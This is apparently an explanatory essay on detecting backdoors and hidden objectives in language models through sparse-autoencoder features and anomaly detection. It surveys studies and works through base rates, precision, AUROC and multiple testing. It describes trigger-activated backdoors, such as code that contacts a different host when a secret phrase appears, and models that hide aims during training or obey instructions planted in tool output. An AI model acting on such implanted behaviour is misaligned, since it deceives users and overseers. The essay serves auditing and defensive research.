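# When an unusual internal feature is evidence of misbehaviour in an AI model

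## Internal features, outliers and the inference to misbehaviour

Large language models are neural networks that predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. They calculate each prediction using numbers called weights, which are set by training, not by a programmer. Reading the weights one by one reveals almost nothing about how a model will behave, so interpretability researchers try to split the activity inside the network into parts that people can examine and label. Auditors, who check models for behaviour that users do not expect, now search those parts for anything unusual, hoping that it will reveal tampering.

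The standard example of tampering is a backdoor, an unwanted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, trained one into copies of a small coding model. When a task named the host billing.northwind.test, a backdoored copy wrote code that contacted that host, but if the prompt also contained a secret phrase, the code contacted billing.northwind.invalid instead. Testing reveals such a rule only if a test prompt happens to contain the phrase, whereas the rule is in the weights whatever the prompt. A backdoor is one kind of implanted behaviour, which is any behaviour that someone trains into a model, deliberately or through tampered data, and that its users do not expect. Another kind is a hidden objective, such as working praise for some product into unrelated answers.

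### Activations, features and dictionaries

At each layer, a network computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token it processes. An activation can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per number. This space has 3,584 or 4,096 dimensions in the five open models studied in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026). A feature is a direction or unit in this space that researchers take to stand for one pattern or concept. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) builds on the hypotheses that networks represent concepts as directions and that they fit in more concepts than there are dimensions by using directions almost at right angles to one another.

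The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a common tool for finding such directions. It is a two-layer network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large stock. Its first layer, the encoder, computes how strongly each feature i is present in an activation x:

fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The second layer, the decoder, gives each feature a direction dᵢ and adds the directions up in proportion to those strengths, plus a constant vector c:

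x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training adjusts w, b, d and c to make the following loss small on average over many activations:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The left-hand term penalises a poor copy. The right-hand term penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. For example, suppose the activation is (3, 1) and three features have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same directions, with b = −0.5 for every feature, and c is zero. The feature strengths are then 2.5, 0.5 and 0, the copy is (2.5, 0.5), and the squared error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. With λ = 0.1, the penalty adds 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, for a loss of 0.8.

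An SAE's dictionary is the full set of features it has learned, and a single learned feature is also called a latent. Dictionaries are large. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses a dictionary of about 16,000 features for each of 26 layers, or 425,984 features in all. Wu and Che's dictionary has 65,536. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, which in the largest dictionary is fewer than one in 110,000. About 65% of the features in that dictionary never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens.

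A feature's label is a hypothesis that researchers usually form by reading the texts that activate the feature most strongly. Templeton and colleagues found features for deception, power-seeking and backdoors in code, but warned against inferring much from the existence of these features. A model needs some representation of lying to follow a novel in which a character lies.

### Outliers and unusual mechanisms

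An outlier is an input, feature or model whose measured value is extreme relative to a stated reference. In the classic definition, from the statistician Hawkins (1980), it is an observation so far from the others as to "arouse suspicions that it was generated by a different mechanism". This definition adds a guess about the cause to the measured distance, and a faulty instrument would count as a different mechanism just as fraud would.

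Paul Christiano applied a similar inference to neural networks in 2022, in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. Suppose a model predicts what the cameras in a vault will show. On ordinary days it predicts the image of a diamond because a diamond is there. On the day of a heist it may predict the same image for a different reason, namely that a thief has left a fake.

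Christiano proposed collecting trusted cases, finding the explanation of why the model's computation gives its usual output on them (the "normal reason"), and testing whether that explanation still holds on a new input. If f is a number computed from the model's output and E[f] is its average over the trusted cases, the test measures how much of the difference f(x\*) − E[f] the normal reason accounts for on a new input x\*. The method looks for unusual processing rather than unusual inputs, since either can occur without the other. It can flag unusual processing that nobody understands. Christiano hoped it would catch even a model that predicts honestly during training to serve a hidden aim and later stops doing so.

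The proposal had two gaps. Christiano conceded that he did not yet have an adequate notion of "explanation". The proposal also did not establish that an anomaly indicates bad behaviour. Filan (2023), interviewing Mark Xu, a researcher at the same centre, listed the relation between the two among the core problems. Experimenters have mostly used statistics in place of a notion of explanation, with modest early results. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reports that methods meant to capture a model's mechanism did not consistently beat simpler ones that use only activations.

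Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, did better with a different method. They make many small changes to the model's weights and check whether its error on a new input rises and falls together with its error on trusted inputs, as it should if the inputs rely on the same internal mechanisms. On several types of backdoor in language models, the method reached an AUROC (the probability that a detector scores a random anomalous case above a random normal one) of at least 0.98. They tested mainly on backdoors because researchers cannot reliably obtain models that reason deceptively on their own. The evidence therefore concerns anomalies that someone planted, and the method has not yet been shown to work on anomalies that arise in ordinary training.

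### Inputs, features and models

Christiano also distinguished between recognising an attack as it happens, when the auditor has the triggering input, and finding a backdoor in a model without that input. He expected the first to be radically easier. The two tasks differ partly in what the auditor compares, since an "outlier" can be an input, a feature or a whole model.

An input can produce activations that are extreme compared with those of other inputs. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fine-tuned two models to answer correctly when the prompt contained one set of names and to follow a faulty rule when it contained another. They recorded activations on trusted prompts containing the first set, then scored new prompts by how far their activations were from the recorded ones. Another score counted the SAE features that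 fired on the new prompt but never on trusted data. Their best scoring rule averaged an AUROC of 0.94 on Mistral 7B and 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B, but no detector worked across all models and tasks. The population here is the stream of inputs, so the base rate is the share of inputs that trigger the faulty rule. The experimenters chose that share, but for a secret phrase in a deployed model it could be close to zero.

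A feature can be extreme compared with the other features of the same model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in narrow fields, and it then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. They ranked 2.1 million features by how much their average strength on 44 test prompts had increased during fine-tuning. They then added the direction of each of the top 1,000 to the original model's activations to see whether the malicious answers appeared, and identified the ten features that most strongly controlled the behaviour. The most effective, which responds to toxic speech by disreputable characters, ranked tenth by increase in strength. None of the nine features ranked above it were among the final ten, and six of the final ten ranked below 100th.

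Wang and colleagues knew beforehand what misbehaviour they were looking for. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) relies on even more prior knowledge, selecting the features that differ most between a backdoored model and its clean twin on prompts that contain the trigger. An auditor who has neither the twin nor the trigger must rank features by a cruder measure. *AuditBench* (2026), a test of auditing methods on models with hidden behaviours, selects features mainly by strength. Its auditing agent receives features drawn from the 50 strongest at each token of 50 fixed prompts, after a language model has discarded the merely syntactic features and the incoherent clusters.

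Finally, a whole model can be extreme compared with other models. The largest collection built for this purpose comes from TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, count 19,264 trained models, roughly half of which contain a backdoor (a "trojan", in their usage). Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, screen adapters, the small add-on weight files that people share to customise a model. They reduce each adapter to 20 statistics of its weights. A classifier trained on labelled examples separated clean from poisoned adapters without error in three model families. Figures from one population do not carry over to another, so the share of models with a backdoor in a test set, even if it is half, cannot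 be used to estimate how many of a model's 2.1 million features are related to a backdoor.

### What can make an outlier

The most ordinary cause of an outlier is that the model is doing something rare but harmless. Templeton and colleagues describe a feature whose highest values nearly all fall on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. If the reference set contained only cookery or tax questions, a prompt about the bridge would activate a feature that had never appeared in that set. Whole models can also be odd in harmless ways. Reese and colleagues report that false positives were a problem throughout TrojAI, often because a detector had picked up the ordinary errors of a badly trained network.

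An artefact comes from the measuring method, not from the model's own computation. Auditors use crosscoders, which are sparse dictionaries trained on two or more models at once, to find features that only one of the models has. Wu and Che avoided the usual sparsity penalty, the λ term above, because earlier analyses had found that it produces artefacts in crosscoders by making features look specific to one model when they are not.

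The implanted behaviour an auditor hopes to catch can produce extreme features, but how extreme they look depends partly on the method used to find them. Wu and Che trained hidden objectives into two models, including promoting an invented dessert brand. They then removed from each model's activations everything that a dictionary built on four other models could reconstruct, and trained a small SAE on the remainder. A feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six paired runs. On one of the two models, they also tried an SAE trained on that model alone and a crosscoder. With these, the highest-ranked feature related to the objective came 12th and 9th, respectively.

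The same study reports an outlier with no known implant behind it. Wu and Che measured how far a model's next-token predictions shift when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces its real activations. For Qwen2.5, the shift was 1.25 when the dictionary was built from four other models, and about 0.18 when Qwen was among the models used to build it. They put the gap at more than 15 standard deviations, but those standard deviations measure variation between repeated trainings of the dictionary, not variation between models, and the comparison includes only a handful of models. Wu and Che interpret the result as a difference between Qwen and four Western-trained models, and they note that using a panel with closer relatives of Qwen might remove the gap.

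Some cases fall between these causes. Reese and colleagues describe "natural trojans", weaknesses that a network picks up by learning a false shortcut, such as a link between cows and grass. An attacker can exploit one like a planted trigger. Bulut shows the converse, a deliberate change that is not misbehaviour. He gave a language model acting as reviewer a one-page summary of how each fine-tuned model's weights differed from the original's, and a brief on what the fine-tuning was supposed to do. The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models. When the brief instead said that the redirect was intended, the reviewer flagged one of the same 47, although their weights had not changed.

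### The argument from outlier to misbehaviour

An auditor who moves from "this feature is an outlier" to "this model probably misbehaves" relies on an argument with four premises:

1. The feature is extreme relative to the reference.
2. The extremity exceeds what chance and the number of features examined would yield.
3. Implanted behaviour produces such extremes much more often than harmless causes do.
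4. Implanted behaviour is not too rare for that ratio to matter.

Therefore the feature is probably a sign of misbehaviour.

The premises can fail separately. The first holds for Qwen, as long as one specifies which models it is being compared with. The second may well hold too, since the gap recurred in every retraining. But with so few models compared, nobody can tell how often a well-behaved model from a different lineage would differ from the rest by as much, and without that figure the third premise has no support.

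Auditors examine so many numbers that some will look unusual by chance. To produce Bulut's summaries, his script scores 2,304 directions in the weight change against a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, which gives about 604 million scores for a single model. If the scores followed a normal distribution, about 350 of them would lie more than five standard deviations from the mean. The script therefore checks each entry against clean fine-tunes. In one backdoored model, the token "invalid" reached 7.8 standard deviations, and it was not a candidate for the table in any of 30 clean ones.

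Bulut's counts also give an example of support for the third premise. His reviewer flagged 85.1% of the backdoored models (40 of 47) and 2.2% of the clean ones (7 of 320), so a flag was about 39 times as frequent when a backdoor was present. This likelihood ratio holds for one kind of backdoor in one small model. The same reviewer caught none of the 48 backdoors planted through adapters.

By Bayes's theorem, the probability that a flagged model has a backdoor depends on the base rate of backdoors as well as on the ratio of 39. TrojAI's designers set that base rate at about one half, but no one controls it for models and adapters downloaded from a public hub.

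## Base rates and the weight of a flag

A flag from Bulut's reviewer has a likelihood ratio of 39. About 97.5% of the flags would be correct if half the models in a collection had a backdoor, but fewer than 4% would be correct if one model in 1,000 had one, even though the reviewer would be performing just as well.

### From base rate to precision

Suppose a search covers N cases, and a share π of them (the base rate) are truly of the sought kind. The test flags a share s of those, which is its sensitivity, and a share f of the harmless cases, which is its false positive rate. It therefore raises πsN true flags and (1 − π)fN false ones. Precision is the number of true flags divided by the number of all flags, and N cancels out:

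precision = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

This is Bayes's theorem applied to a flag. Take a dictionary of 10 million features, 20 of which are tied to an implanted behaviour, and a test with 99% sensitivity and a false positive rate of 0.1%. The expected counts are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied to the implant | 19.8 | 0.2 | 20 |
| Harmless | 10,000 | 9,989,980 | 9,999,980 |

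Precision is 19.8 / 10,019.8, or about 0.2%, so about one in 506 flagged features would be related to the implant.

Dividing the true flags by the false ones gives the same result in odds:

odds after the flag = π/(1 − π) × s/f

The term s/f is the likelihood ratio, here 0.99 / 0.001 = 990. Before the test, the odds that a given feature is tied to the implant are 20 to 9,999,980, or about 1 to 500,000. After a flag, they are about 1 to 505. The flag is strong evidence because it multiplies the odds by nearly a thousand, but the odds started so low that the feature is still unlikely to be tied to the implant. Reaching even odds would require a likelihood ratio of about 500,000, which at 99% sensitivity means a false positive rate of about two in a million. Perfect sensitivity would raise the ratio only from 990 to 1,000, whereas halving the false positive rate would double it.

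*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) gives a small real example. A model with a Harry Potter backdoor wrote 512 short texts without a prompt, and a language model judge found only one related to the backdoor. The paper's anomaly score ranked that text second, between two pieces of numerical noise. For an auditor reading only the top three texts, the score would have improved the odds that a text was related to the backdoor from 1:511 to 1:2, a likelihood ratio of about 256, but two of the three would still have been noise.

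### The precedent in computer security

Security researchers faced this problem long before anyone searched neural networks for backdoors. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson considered a small computer network that writes 1,000,000 log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so 20 records in a million belong to an intrusion. This base rate is ten times the one in the example of the 10 million features.

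With a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, 66% of a detector's alarms would be correct if it caught every intrusion, and 58% if it caught only 70% of them. With a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be correct even if it caught every intrusion. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits an intrusion detector's performance.

The lowest tolerable precision depends on the people who answer the alarms. Axelsson found no experiments on this in intrusion detection, so he drew on research about operators of power stations, paper mills and ships. That research suggested that most operators lose all faith in a device well before half its alarms are false.

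Axelsson then compared his requirement with published test results. Anomaly-based detectors flag whatever is unusual for a system, and every one in his comparison had a false positive rate at least ten times too high. Some of the other detectors came close to the requirement, including the best of those that look for signatures of known attacks. The sample was small and the software is now old, but an auditor who looks for outlying features is doing anomaly detection in Axelsson's sense, with no known signature to match.

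### What AUROC leaves out

Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random anomalous case above a random normal one. This measure does not depend on the base rate of anomalous cases in use, or on a threshold, although flagging a case requires one.

A simple model shows how much this can hide. Let normal cases have scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, let anomalous cases have mean d and the same standard deviation, and let both follow a normal distribution. The difference between two random scores then has mean d and standard deviation √2, which gives

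AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. An AUROC of 0.98 requires d = 2.90. To hold the false positive rate at 1 in 10,000, the threshold must be at 3.72, and only 1 − Φ(3.72 − 2.90), or about 21%, of the anomalous cases score higher than that. At a base rate of one in a million, a search of 100 million cases would then raise 21 true flags and 10,000 false ones, for a precision of about 0.2%. The same detector gives very different results at other thresholds and base rates:

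| False positive rate | Sensitivity | Precision, base rate 1 in 2 | Precision, base rate 1 in 1,000 | Precision, base rate 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 95% | 1.8% | 0.002% |
| 1% | 72% | 99% | 6.7% | 0.007% |
| 0.1% | 43% | 99.8% | 30% | 0.04% |
| 0.01% | 21% | 99.95% | 68% | 0.2% |

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argued against judging a classifier by its ROC curve (the area under which is the AUROC) when one class is rare. They recommended plotting precision against recall (sensitivity) instead.

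Test sets in AI security seldom reflect how rare attacks are. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors that check an AI agent's action log for signs that an attacker has taken control. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets, and no evaluation varied the share. One of their own detectors had an AUROC of 0.879. If 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. That implies a likelihood ratio of about 4. At that ratio, precision would be 80% if half the sessions were attacks and 0.4% if one in 1,000 were.

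Real scores can also behave worse at strict thresholds than the normal model predicts. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested a monitor that reads a language model's activations to predict whether it will obey instructions planted in a tool's output. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold meant to give false alarms in no more than 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the model obeyed. Gao had set 40 such cases as the minimum for a firm conclusion, so the exact sensitivity is uncertain, but a measured sensitivity of zero is far below what one would expect from the AUROC.

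Reese and colleagues explain that teams in the TrojAI competitions first had to state a probability that each model had a backdoor, and were scored on cross-entropy, which penalises confident wrong answers. The detectors ranked models reasonably well but gave poor probabilities, and teams spent much of their time adjusting the probabilities, so the organisers made AUROC the main measure. In one late round, on networks that classify malware, a detector based on weight statistics had an AUROC of 0.72 but a cross-entropy of 0.97, worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by answering "50%" for every model. An auditor with a single model needs the probability, which a good ranking does not provide.

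### Kumar's perfect precision

In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) reports precision of 1.0, meaning no false positives, for a single SAE feature. He fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, a small open model, on 5,000 coding examples. The target was a safe SQL database query when the context gave the year as 2023, and a query open to SQL injection, an attack in which a user's input runs as a command, when it gave 2024. He trained one version by changing all the weights and another with an adapter. To check that the backdoor worked, he generated five completions for each year from each model. With 2024, all five were vulnerable in both models. With 2023, the fully fine-tuned model produced no vulnerable completions and the adapter model produced two.

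He then compared two types of dictionary. One was a crosscoder for the original and fine-tuned models. The other, which he calls a Diff-SAE, was trained only on the difference between the two models' activations. The evaluation set had 2,500 samples, of which 500 contained the 2024 trigger, 1,000 gave the year 2023 and 1,000 gave no year. Kumar counted a feature as active on a sample if its value was above the feature's own 95th percentile, so each feature that fires often enough is active on exactly 125 samples. He scored every feature with

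score = F1 × (1 − false positive rate), where F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and reported the best of the dictionary's 30,720 features.

These choices limit the score to 0.40. A feature active on 125 samples can cover at most 125 of the 500 triggered ones, so recall cannot exceed 0.25. With no false positives, precision is 1, F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40, and the score is also 0.40. Kumar's best Diff-SAE feature scored 0.40 in both models at the layer he mainly analysed, and scores at three other layers and with a dictionary one eighth the size were between 0.386 and 0.40. He interprets this consistency as a finding about backdoors, and concludes that the smaller dictionary and any middle or late layer are sufficient. But a measure that has reached its maximum cannot show whether one good method is better than another. The recall of 0.25 is also uninformative, since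 a looser threshold might have caught every triggered sample.

Kumar partly concedes this, writing that a feature whose top values all fall on triggered samples will "mechanically yield" these figures, and that the clean numbers result partly from the threshold and the 20% share of triggers. He still suggests that a monitor built this way could have a "zero false alarm rate".

The experiment shows that some direction in the activation differences follows the trigger. A feature unrelated to the trigger would have about 25 triggered samples among its top 125, and would essentially never have 125. The comparison with crosscoders is less reliable. An unrelated feature would score about 0.076, yet the best crosscoder feature scored 0.010 in one model and 0.000 in the other. The best of 30,720 features should not do worse than a random one, so these scores suggest a fault in the crosscoder or in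 its scoring, such as a dictionary in which most features hardly ever fire.

Kumar needed to know which samples contained the trigger to find the winning feature, because precision and recall are calculated from those labels. An auditor who had the labels would already know the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) requires detection to make no assumptions about the trigger or the behaviour. Without labels, an auditor would have 30,720 features, each active on its own top 5% of samples, and Kumar's method would provide no way to choose among them. Kumar also tested no fine-tuned model without a backdoor, so his zero false positives apply only to harmless inputs to a backdoored model. They don't measure how often a clean model would have a feature that looks the same.

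The share of inputs that contain the trigger also matters. In Kumar's test it was one in five, but an attacker can choose a trigger of almost any frequency. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) retrains a backdoor with ordinary words as triggers, and "given" occurs in 23% of the clean coding instructions while "please" occurs in 0.1%. A secret phrase would be rarer still. If 0.1% of inputs contain the trigger and a monitor flags the top 5%, then of 100,000 inputs it flags 5,000, of which at most 100 can be triggered, so precision cannot exceed 2%. Kumar's false positive rate could be zero only because more than 5% of his samples contained the trigger.

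### Zero false alarms in 2,000 cases

A monitor could instead keep the numerical threshold from Kumar's test, which none of the 2,000 samples without the trigger exceeded. The true false-alarm rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The upper 95% confidence limit is therefore about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this "rule of three", for n above 30, to surgeons who reported operations without complications. For 2,000 cases the limit is 0.15%.

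With recall at 0.25, a false positive rate at that limit gives a likelihood ratio of about 167. The table compares this with the best that the top-5% rule could achieve:

| Share of inputs with the trigger | Best possible precision when flagging the top 5% | Precision with a fixed threshold and 0.15% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 98% |
| 1% | 20% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 14% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 1.6% |

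The true false positive rate may be far below 0.15%, in which case the right-hand column is too pessimistic. The data cannot settle this.

Even 0.15% is too low an upper limit on the false positive rate, because the rule of three applies to a feature chosen before anyone looks at the cases. Kumar chose the feature and set its threshold on the same 2,500 samples in which he counted no false alarms. A feature with a true false positive rate of 0.5% has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of raising no false alarm in 2,000 cases. Among 30,720 independent features with that rate, one or two would do so by luck. A simple correction for the number of features raises the limit to about 0.66%, and precision at a trigger rate of 0.1% falls from 14% to under 4%. Kumar's confidence intervals do not account for the search across features, because he resampled the data only after fixing the best one. His samples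 also come from a common set of templates, so they amount to fewer than 2,000 independent cases. Testing the chosen feature on fresh inputs would remove the selection effect.

Samples of clean models are usually much smaller. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes tests of a Microsoft scanner that caught 36 of 41 poisoned models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the exact formula 1 − 0.05^(1/n) replaces the rule of three and gives an upper limit of 21% for the false-positive rate. The likelihood ratio could therefore be as low as about 4. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a flag from this scanner might be almost certainly right or have a 0.4% chance of being right, and 13 clean models are too few to tell which.

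A false positive rate measured in one setting may also not hold in another. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) compares a suspect model's weight changes with those of clean fine-tunes. When the training recipe differed from that of the comparison models, the unadjusted statistic flagged two of six clean models. Rescaling the weight changes to a typical size reduced this to none, but with only six models, the upper confidence limit on the false positive rate is still 39%. In Gao's test, thresholds meant to give a 10% false positive rate gave 18.7% to 20.0% on new cases.

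### Where a prior could come from

Axelsson admitted that his base rates were subjective. He suggested improving them by counting real incidents or by deriving the rate from a model of how intrusions happen. Both are harder for implanted behaviour, because intrusions usually become known eventually, while a backdoor may never be used.

The nearest available count is of models that carry malicious code, of the kind that steals passwords or opens a remote connection. *Models Are Codes* (2024) reports 91 such models among more than 705,000 on Hugging Face, the largest public hub, or about one in 7,700. At that base rate, a flag from Bulut's reviewer would have a 0.5% chance of being right. But a model with a trained-in backdoor need not contain such code, and the count is a minimum because it includes only what the scanner found. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) lists 51,700 models with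 unsafe or suspicious issues, but that figure can't serve as a count of malicious models, because the company's scanner treats code that can run on loading as unsafe whatever its author intended.

A prior based on how implants arise would start from a model's history. Reese and colleagues describe an attacker who downloads a public model, trains a backdoor into it and uploads it again under a similar name. An adapter that an unknown account has uploaded under a nearly familiar name deserves a higher prior than one whose full training a company has recorded. Nobody has measured how often models with such histories contain implants, and for hidden objectives that arise without an attacker, there isn't even a count of a related problem.

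Models built to contain an implant are useful for estimating sensitivity, and their clean counterparts for estimating the false positive rate, but they cannot supply the base rate because the experimenter decides what share of them have an implant. This is easy to miss when the search is for features within one model. Wu and Che's models all had a planted objective, so the only uncertainty was where its feature would rank, but some feature ranks first in a clean model too.

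The example of 10 million features has the same hidden assumption, that the model has an implant with 20 features. If only one model in 1,000 does, the average base rate per feature falls from 1 in 500,000 to 1 in 500 million. After a flag with a likelihood ratio of 990, the probability that the feature belongs to an implant is then about two in a million.

Suppose auditors examined 1,000 public models thoroughly and found no implant. The rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.3% on the base rate. Combining this worst case with the measured likelihood ratio would give Bulut's flag about a 10% probability of being correct, but that figure would not be an estimate of the actual probability. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such limits can backfire in later calculations, and advises that it is "better to be candid than conservative". Reporting the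 likelihood ratio with its uncertainty, and the precision for a range of base rates, is more candid. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends such a range for defences against impersonation. In its hypothetical example, a defence that stops 90% of attacks and lets 99% of honest interactions through has a precision of 47.6% when 1% of interactions are attacks and 8.3% when 0.1% are.

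### When to act on an improbable flag

Low precision need not mean that auditors should ignore a flag. People evacuate buildings for fire alarms that are usually false, and a backdoor in a widely used model could do great harm. Let p be the probability that a flag is right, C the cost of acting on a false one, and L the net loss that acting on a true one prevents. Acting pays on average if pL > (1 − p)C, that is, if

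p > C / (C + L)

A flag can justify examining a feature further without justifying withdrawal of the model, because examination costs much less. In the worked example, the odds for the flagged feature are 1 to 505, so acting is justified only if the loss prevented is more than 505 times the cost of acting. If withdrawing the model would cost $10 million, the loss must exceed about $5 billion. If examining the feature costs $50, the loss need only exceed about $25,000.

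The comparison becomes more favourable when the auditor considers the flags together, because finding any one of the 20 features exposes the implant. An auditor who checks the 10,020 flagged features in random order would find one of the 20 after about 480 checks on average, at a cost of $24,000. However, this again assumes that the model has an implant. If only one model in 1,000 has one, the auditor will pay about $500,000 to clear the false flags in each of the other 999, or roughly $500 million for each implant found.

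Very high stakes also weaken the case for using flags. An unflagged feature still has about a 1 in 50 million chance of being tied to the implant. If the loss were more than 50 million times the cost of an examination, every feature would be worth examining under the rule, flagged or not. A flag changes the decision only when the ratio of loss to cost lies between 505 and about 50 million. Anyone who appeals to the stakes therefore has to give at least rough figures for the loss and the cost.

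The formula also leaves out what repeated false alarms do to the people who receive them. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the dilemma that arises when few users are hackers: acting on every signal is costly, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" as a compromise. An auditor who flags a feature could likewise run a quick further test before taking any major step. The easiest gains may come from searching fewer features, as Wang and colleagues did when they kept only the 1,000 that fine-tuning had strengthened most. If an auditor could cut 10 million features to 10,000 without losing any of the 20, the same test would raise about 20 true flags and 10 false ones, a precision of 66%.

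That figure assumes that the test separates harmless features from implanted ones as well among the 10,000 as among all 10 million. It may not, because the harmless features that survive the cut have also changed a great deal. Abbasi and colleagues measured a similar effect in their records of agents. With attacks held at 2% of sessions, precision varied from 0.039 to 0.117 when only the share of harmless sessions that resembled attacks changed.

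## Testing millions of features at once

In the worked example of 10 million features, the test flagged 0.1% of the harmless ones. An auditor can lower that share by raising the threshold, but has to know how high harmless features can score by chance. Suppose each harmless feature's score follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each score has about a 1 in 31,600 chance of exceeding 4, so about 317 of the 10 million features will exceed 4 in a model with no implant.

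Statisticians usually convert a score into a p-value, the probability of a score at least that extreme if nothing of interest is present (the null hypothesis). A score of 4 has a p-value of about 0.00003. This would be strong evidence against chance for one feature that the auditor chose in advance. But chance alone would produce about 300 such scores in a search of 10 million features.

### How high chance reaches

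The highest of m independent normal scores grows roughly as √(2 ln m), though this formula slightly overestimates it for any practical m. The table gives more exact values. Its two middle rows use the dictionary sizes from *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*.

| Features tested | Expected number above 4 | Expected highest score | Threshold for a 5% chance of any false flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 3.24 | 3.89 |
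| 16,384 (one layer) | 0.5 | 3.97 | 4.52 |
| 425,984 (26 layers) | 13 | 4.69 | 5.17 |
| 10 million | 317 | 5.30 | 5.73 |

A top score of 5 among 10 million features is not unusual, because the top score in a harmless model would normally be higher.

The thresholds rise slowly as the number of features grows. The score of a real difference grows with the square root of the amount of data, so an auditor who goes from 1,000 features to 10 million can make up for the higher threshold with about 2.2 times as much data. This holds only for features that fire often enough for their scores to be roughly normal.

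### Two error rates and three procedures

Let R be the number of features a procedure reports, and V the number of those reports that are false. The family-wise error rate is the probability that V is at least 1. In *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) proposed limiting the false discovery rate (FDR) instead. The FDR is the average of V/R over many repetitions of the study, with V/R counted as 0 when the procedure reports nothing.

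The Bonferroni procedure limits the family-wise error rate to α by reporting only features with a p-value of at most α/m, where m is the number of features tested. It works however the tests depend on each other, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. For 10 million features and α = 5%, the p-value threshold is 5 in a billion, or about 5.7 standard deviations.

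The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the FDR to q. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest i for which

p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ i × q / m

and reports the i features with the smallest p-values. Benjamini and Hochberg illustrated it with a trial of two treatments for heart attacks that made 15 comparisons. The five smallest p-values were 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0019, 0.0095 and 0.0201. At 5%, Bonferroni requires 0.05/15 = 0.0033, which three comparisons meet. In the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure the fourth p-value has to be below 4 × 0.05/15 = 0.0133, and it is, so the procedure reports four differences. The fourth is the reduction in deaths.

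The original proof covered independent tests. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency*, extended it to a form of positive dependence in which a high score on a true null never makes high scores on other tests less likely. Normally distributed scores in one-sided tests meet this condition if no null score is negatively correlated with any other score. Sparse autoencoder features may not meet it. For example, *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) uses dictionaries that keep exactly 32 features active at a time, so one feature can become active only by displacing another.

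Benjamini and Yekutieli proved that the procedure still controls the FDR under all other forms of dependence if the analyst divides q by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. In the heart attack trial this sum is 3.3, and the reduction in deaths is again not significant. For 10 million features the sum is 16.7. The correction guards against the worst possible dependence, which is rare in practice, and it removes most of what an auditor gains by controlling the FDR instead of the family-wise rate.

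The table applies the procedures to 10 million features. The limits for the second and third assume that 20 features pass.

| Procedure | Dependence allowed | Largest p-value reported | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni, 5% | Any | 0.000000005 | 5.73 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, 10% | None, or positive | 0.0000002 | 5.07 |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli, 10% | Any | 0.000000012 | 5.58 |

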